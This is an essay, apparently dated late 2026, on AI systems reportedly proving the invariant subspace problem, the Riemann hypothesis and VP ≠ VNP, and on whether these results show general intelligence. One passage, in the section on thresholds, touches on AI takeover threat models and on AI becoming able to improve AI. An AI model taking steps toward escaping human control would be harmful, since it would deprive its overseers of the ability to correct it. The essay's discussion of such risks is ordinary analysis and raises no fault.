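| 2 December | Anthropic releases Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem |

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula predicts about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 when the limit is a million.

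VP ≠ VNP is about how many arithmetic operations a calculation needs. The determinant of a two-by-two table of numbers, with a and b above c and d, is ad − bc. The permanent is the same with a plus sign, ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, both formulas have about 2.4 quintillion terms. A shortcut gives the determinant after a few thousand multiplications, but nobody had found a comparable one for the permanent. The new proofs, which VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes as nearly simultaneous, show that no comparable shortcut works for tables of every size.

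OpenAI's October results came from giving one model about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report 372 results, of which OpenAI counts 63% as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. They estimate the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples to other people's conjectures.

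### What was new in one proof

Turning a globe moves almost every point inside it, but the axis stays where it is, and points on the plane through the equator stay on that plane. The axis and the plane are invariant subspaces of the rotation, meaning that the rotation never moves a point out of them. In a space with finitely many dimensions (at least two) and complex numbers as coordinates, every linear transformation has an invariant subspace besides the zero point and the whole space. Mathematicians wanted to know whether this also holds in Hilbert space, which has infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles. They considered only bounded operators, which are linear transformations that stretch nothing by more than some fixed factor.

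Experts had gotten this question wrong before. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced in 2013 that the answer was yes, then withdrew their paper after a gap in the argument was found within days. Per Enflo, who helped show in the 1980s that the answer is no in a more general kind of space, claimed in 2023 that it was yes in Hilbert space. Claude's proof constructs an operator that has no such subspace, which shows that the answer there is no.

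The construction starts from simple blocks. One such block turns (a, b, c) into (0, a, b), so applying it three times always gives (0, 0, 0). This block has obvious invariant subspaces, such as the triples that begin with 0. Claude's proof builds operators from larger and larger blocks and takes their limit. The limit has no invariant subspaces, even though every operator in the sequence does.

OpenAI had used a similar construction in October to settle an easier question, about subspaces that are mapped into themselves not only by the operator T but also by every operator that commutes with T. (Two operators commute if applying them in either order gives the same result.) OpenAI's proof used projections that commute with T to separate the blocks. A projection flattens the whole space onto a part of it, as the midday sun casts shadows of objects on the ground.

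These projections can't work for the harder question. Suppose a projection P flattens the space onto a part M and commutes with T. If x is in M, then Px = x, so P(Tx) = T(Px) = Tx. Since P leaves Tx unchanged, Tx is also in M. M is therefore an invariant subspace, which a counterexample must not have.

Claude read OpenAI's construction on 5 November, while it was working on the problem, and had a proof by 14 November. It replaced the projections with small disturbances that couple copies of the same block to each other. The paper is five pages long. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the site Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. Three separate checking programs accepted the proof. The mathematician Cătălin Badea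 has published a walkthrough for human readers.

The coupling was new, but the blocks came from earlier work. Much good human mathematics combines old and new ideas in this way, and a mathematician who had thought of the coupling would get credit for an important idea.

### A line crossed, or a steep climb

VentureBeat concluded from the November results that "the threshold has clearly been crossed". *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus still expected a solution in the 2040s, and that just before the announcement they expected one in about 2035. These forecasters were wrong about the speed of progress, but that does not show that a threshold was crossed, because progress could have been gradual and very fast.

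At least one partial result preceded the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that certain points, the nontrivial zeros of Riemann's zeta function, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had long known that every zero was less than 1/2 away from the line, but couldn't prove any smaller limit. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that AI had already lowered the limit to 3/8 before the final proof lowered it to 0.

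OpenAI's model got a result on about 9% of the problems it tried. Most mathematicians never solve a famous open problem, so this low success rate doesn't show that the model is only partly general. Differences between kinds of work are more useful for deciding between the two views. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the best public models, failed on more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, while related models were settling questions that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. In physics, VentureBeat mentions a "candidate framework" for quantum gravity, but a computer can't verify a theory of nature the way it can verify a proof.

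This unevenness fits the graded view well, since mathematics is the field where a system can most easily check its own work. But a universal explainer with no laboratory would also do better at mathematics than at biology. Deutsch said on Sana's podcast Strange Loop that faster thinking would speed up a pure mathematician but not an astronomer who must wait three years for satellite data.

The record is harder to reconcile with Ruthenis's view. If these systems aren't AGIs, then original research doesn't require one. If they are, the next few years should show whether he was right to expect only a small margin between a system becoming general and becoming able to take over. Yudkowsky compared the Riemann proof to a company making a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, when weapons need about 90%. In that comparison there is a dangerous threshold, but there are also real differences of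 degree below it. Mowshowitz quotes him as worrying that the same methods could make AI very good at anything people can definitively test, including the work of improving AI.

### Whose ideas were they?

Deutsch could give people the credit, as he did with the trading program, and for the Riemann hypothesis he would be partly right. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and then guiding the work towards the right version of the real problem. The mathematician Steven Strogatz called Alpöge and the AI a "very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse," according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

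But Alpöge also wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof is based on an argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity. For example, the polynomial (x − 2)³ has a triple zero at x = 2, which mathematicians can detect by differentiating it. Nobody can differentiate a whole number in the same way, so Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that the chain should have √X links for primes up to X, or 1,000 links for primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would astonish other mathematicians.

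The idea of looking for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis contributed very little by itself, since people had been looking for one since the nineteenth century. Claude made a valuable contribution by supplying some of the steps that nobody had been able to supply. Human direction explains even less of the invariant subspace proof. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and helped improve the writing only after the model had found the proof.

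Alternatively, the systems may apply methods from their training very widely without having any general ability to invent new ones. The mathematician Roman Sauer gives some evidence for this in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). He describes a trick of his own that replaces a manifold (a curved space, such as the surface of a ball) with an object from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used the trick in its solutions to two problems that, he writes, "could not be farther apart". He called both solutions "deeply creative".

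Sauer also repeated a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If reusing a method ruled out general intelligence, Sauer wouldn't have it either. A more useful question is whether AI systems also produce methods that weren't in the literature. The coupled blocks and the long chain of theta lifts look like examples, and mathematicians will learn how much they matter by trying them on other problems. Ruthenis, however, said he would be convinced by a new field, and these are only new methods.

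### Answers without reasons

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration against the way AI companies were using their subject. In the text, which Tao (2026) posted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields, but object to treating such problems as a benchmark. The Chinese business newspaper 第一财经 (2026), in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, reports their reasoning. Famous problems are landmarks, and solving one used to mean that someone had found a new insight or method, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until students could learn it. The medallists see solving problems as a way to reach understanding and a rough measure of it, and they fear that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts will destroy the conditions in which ideas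 grow.

The Riemann proof is a good example of what worried them. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. His attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Romero quotes his description of it as an "unreadable travesty of slop". Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, said that the object of mathematics is the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it at all. De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof must be something people can share, understand and learn from, so by their definition the Riemann hypothesis doesn't have a proof yet.

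People are already making the argument easier to follow. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, produced a Lean version of about 76,000 lines within five days. Rubinstein has also written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, though it still assumes thirteen of the statements it needs without proving them. Deutsch holds that a good explanation is hard to vary. The first version fell well short of that, since Sernau could replace it with one less than a hundredth as long.

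The complaint doesn't apply to the invariant subspace proof, which is short enough for an expert to read. It also doesn't show that AI systems lack understanding, because the medallists were concerned with what *people* understand. They accepted that AI might produce correct and new mathematical ideas, but argued that these wouldn't come alive unless mathematicians developed them and connected them to the rest of the subject. That is a reason to worry about mathematics as a profession, but it doesn't settle whether the system that found the idea is generally intelligent.

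Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that standards of understanding change. He pointed to the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof that took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. If people can count that as knowledge, an argument that takes many mathematicians years to interpret might count too.

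### Altman's question to Deutsch

In September 2025 Sam Altman asked Deutsch whether a future model, GPT-8, would convince him that it was a general intelligence if it worked out quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch said it would. He added that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking mainly involves choosing motivations, not turning a given motivation into actions.

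Altman's test already required the model to explain why it had chosen the problem, and Deutsch's remark about motivations was part of the same response, which he gave before any of the results of 2026. This counts against the suspicion critics might have that he was making the test harder because AI kept passing the old ones.

In 2011 Deutsch expected an extended conversation to expose any program that couldn't think. By 2025 he wanted a major discovery and the story behind it. Both tests ask whether the program or its makers created the knowledge. On Strange Loop he set a stricter standard. When his hosts asked what would be a sign that AGI was coming, he said it would be a theory of what general intelligence is, which would tell programmers what to build, and not anything in a machine. Nobody has such a theory of people either, and he accepts their stories as evidence, so it seems fair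 to accept a machine's story too.

The mathematical results of 2026 meet some of Altman's conditions. The discoveries are real, and Alpöge's letter includes a timeline of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. But the history of most of OpenAI's results is missing, and Leech and colleagues note that only ten come with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. People chose the problems in both cases.

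Deutsch has a principled reason to care about that choice. On the podcast he called adding 357 and 753 in one's head "mindless", because the objective is fixed in advance. A gardener has no fixed idea of what a garden is, and works out what this one should be while making it. Proving a given theorem also has a fixed objective, so Deutsch could call it mindless too. But then he would have to say the same of a person who proved the Riemann hypothesis, and hardly anyone would agree.

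Choosing one's own goals also seems separate from the ability to reach them. A physicist who spends her career on problems her employer picks is still generally intelligent. Companies train their models to do what users ask, so if a model never picks its own problems, the reason may be that training rather than a lack of ability. Researchers could test this by giving a model a large budget and no task, then asking specialists a year later whether it had worked on anything worthwhile.

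### What is still missing

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis listed learning after training and long-term memory among the abilities AI systems lacked. The proofs show how much a system can do without changing its own network. Claude could use OpenAI's construction by reading it. The Riemann proof filled 175,187 files, which served as the system's notebooks, and later steps could rely on any result that Lean had accepted. But a mathematician also finishes a long project with better judgement about which approaches to try next, and a model doesn't keep that judgement unless its makers record it somehow or train the model again.

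According to VentureBeat, people still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and make sense of the results. Choosing definitions may be another job that people still do. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls a piece of his own research in which the rest followed "more or less organically" once he had the definitions right. A system that excels at proving theorems might still be poor at seeing which concepts are worth defining.

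Within a week of the Riemann announcement, a fellow researcher made a stronger version of this complaint to the mathematician Olle Häggström, saying that AI can't be truly creative because no AI has ever come up with a *question* as good as the Riemann hypothesis. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) calls this moving the goalposts. The standard is very high, since almost no mathematician has asked a question that good either, and it would take a long time to apply. When Riemann wrote down his conjecture in 1859, he said he had put the proof aside after a few brief attempts because he didn't need it for what he was working on.
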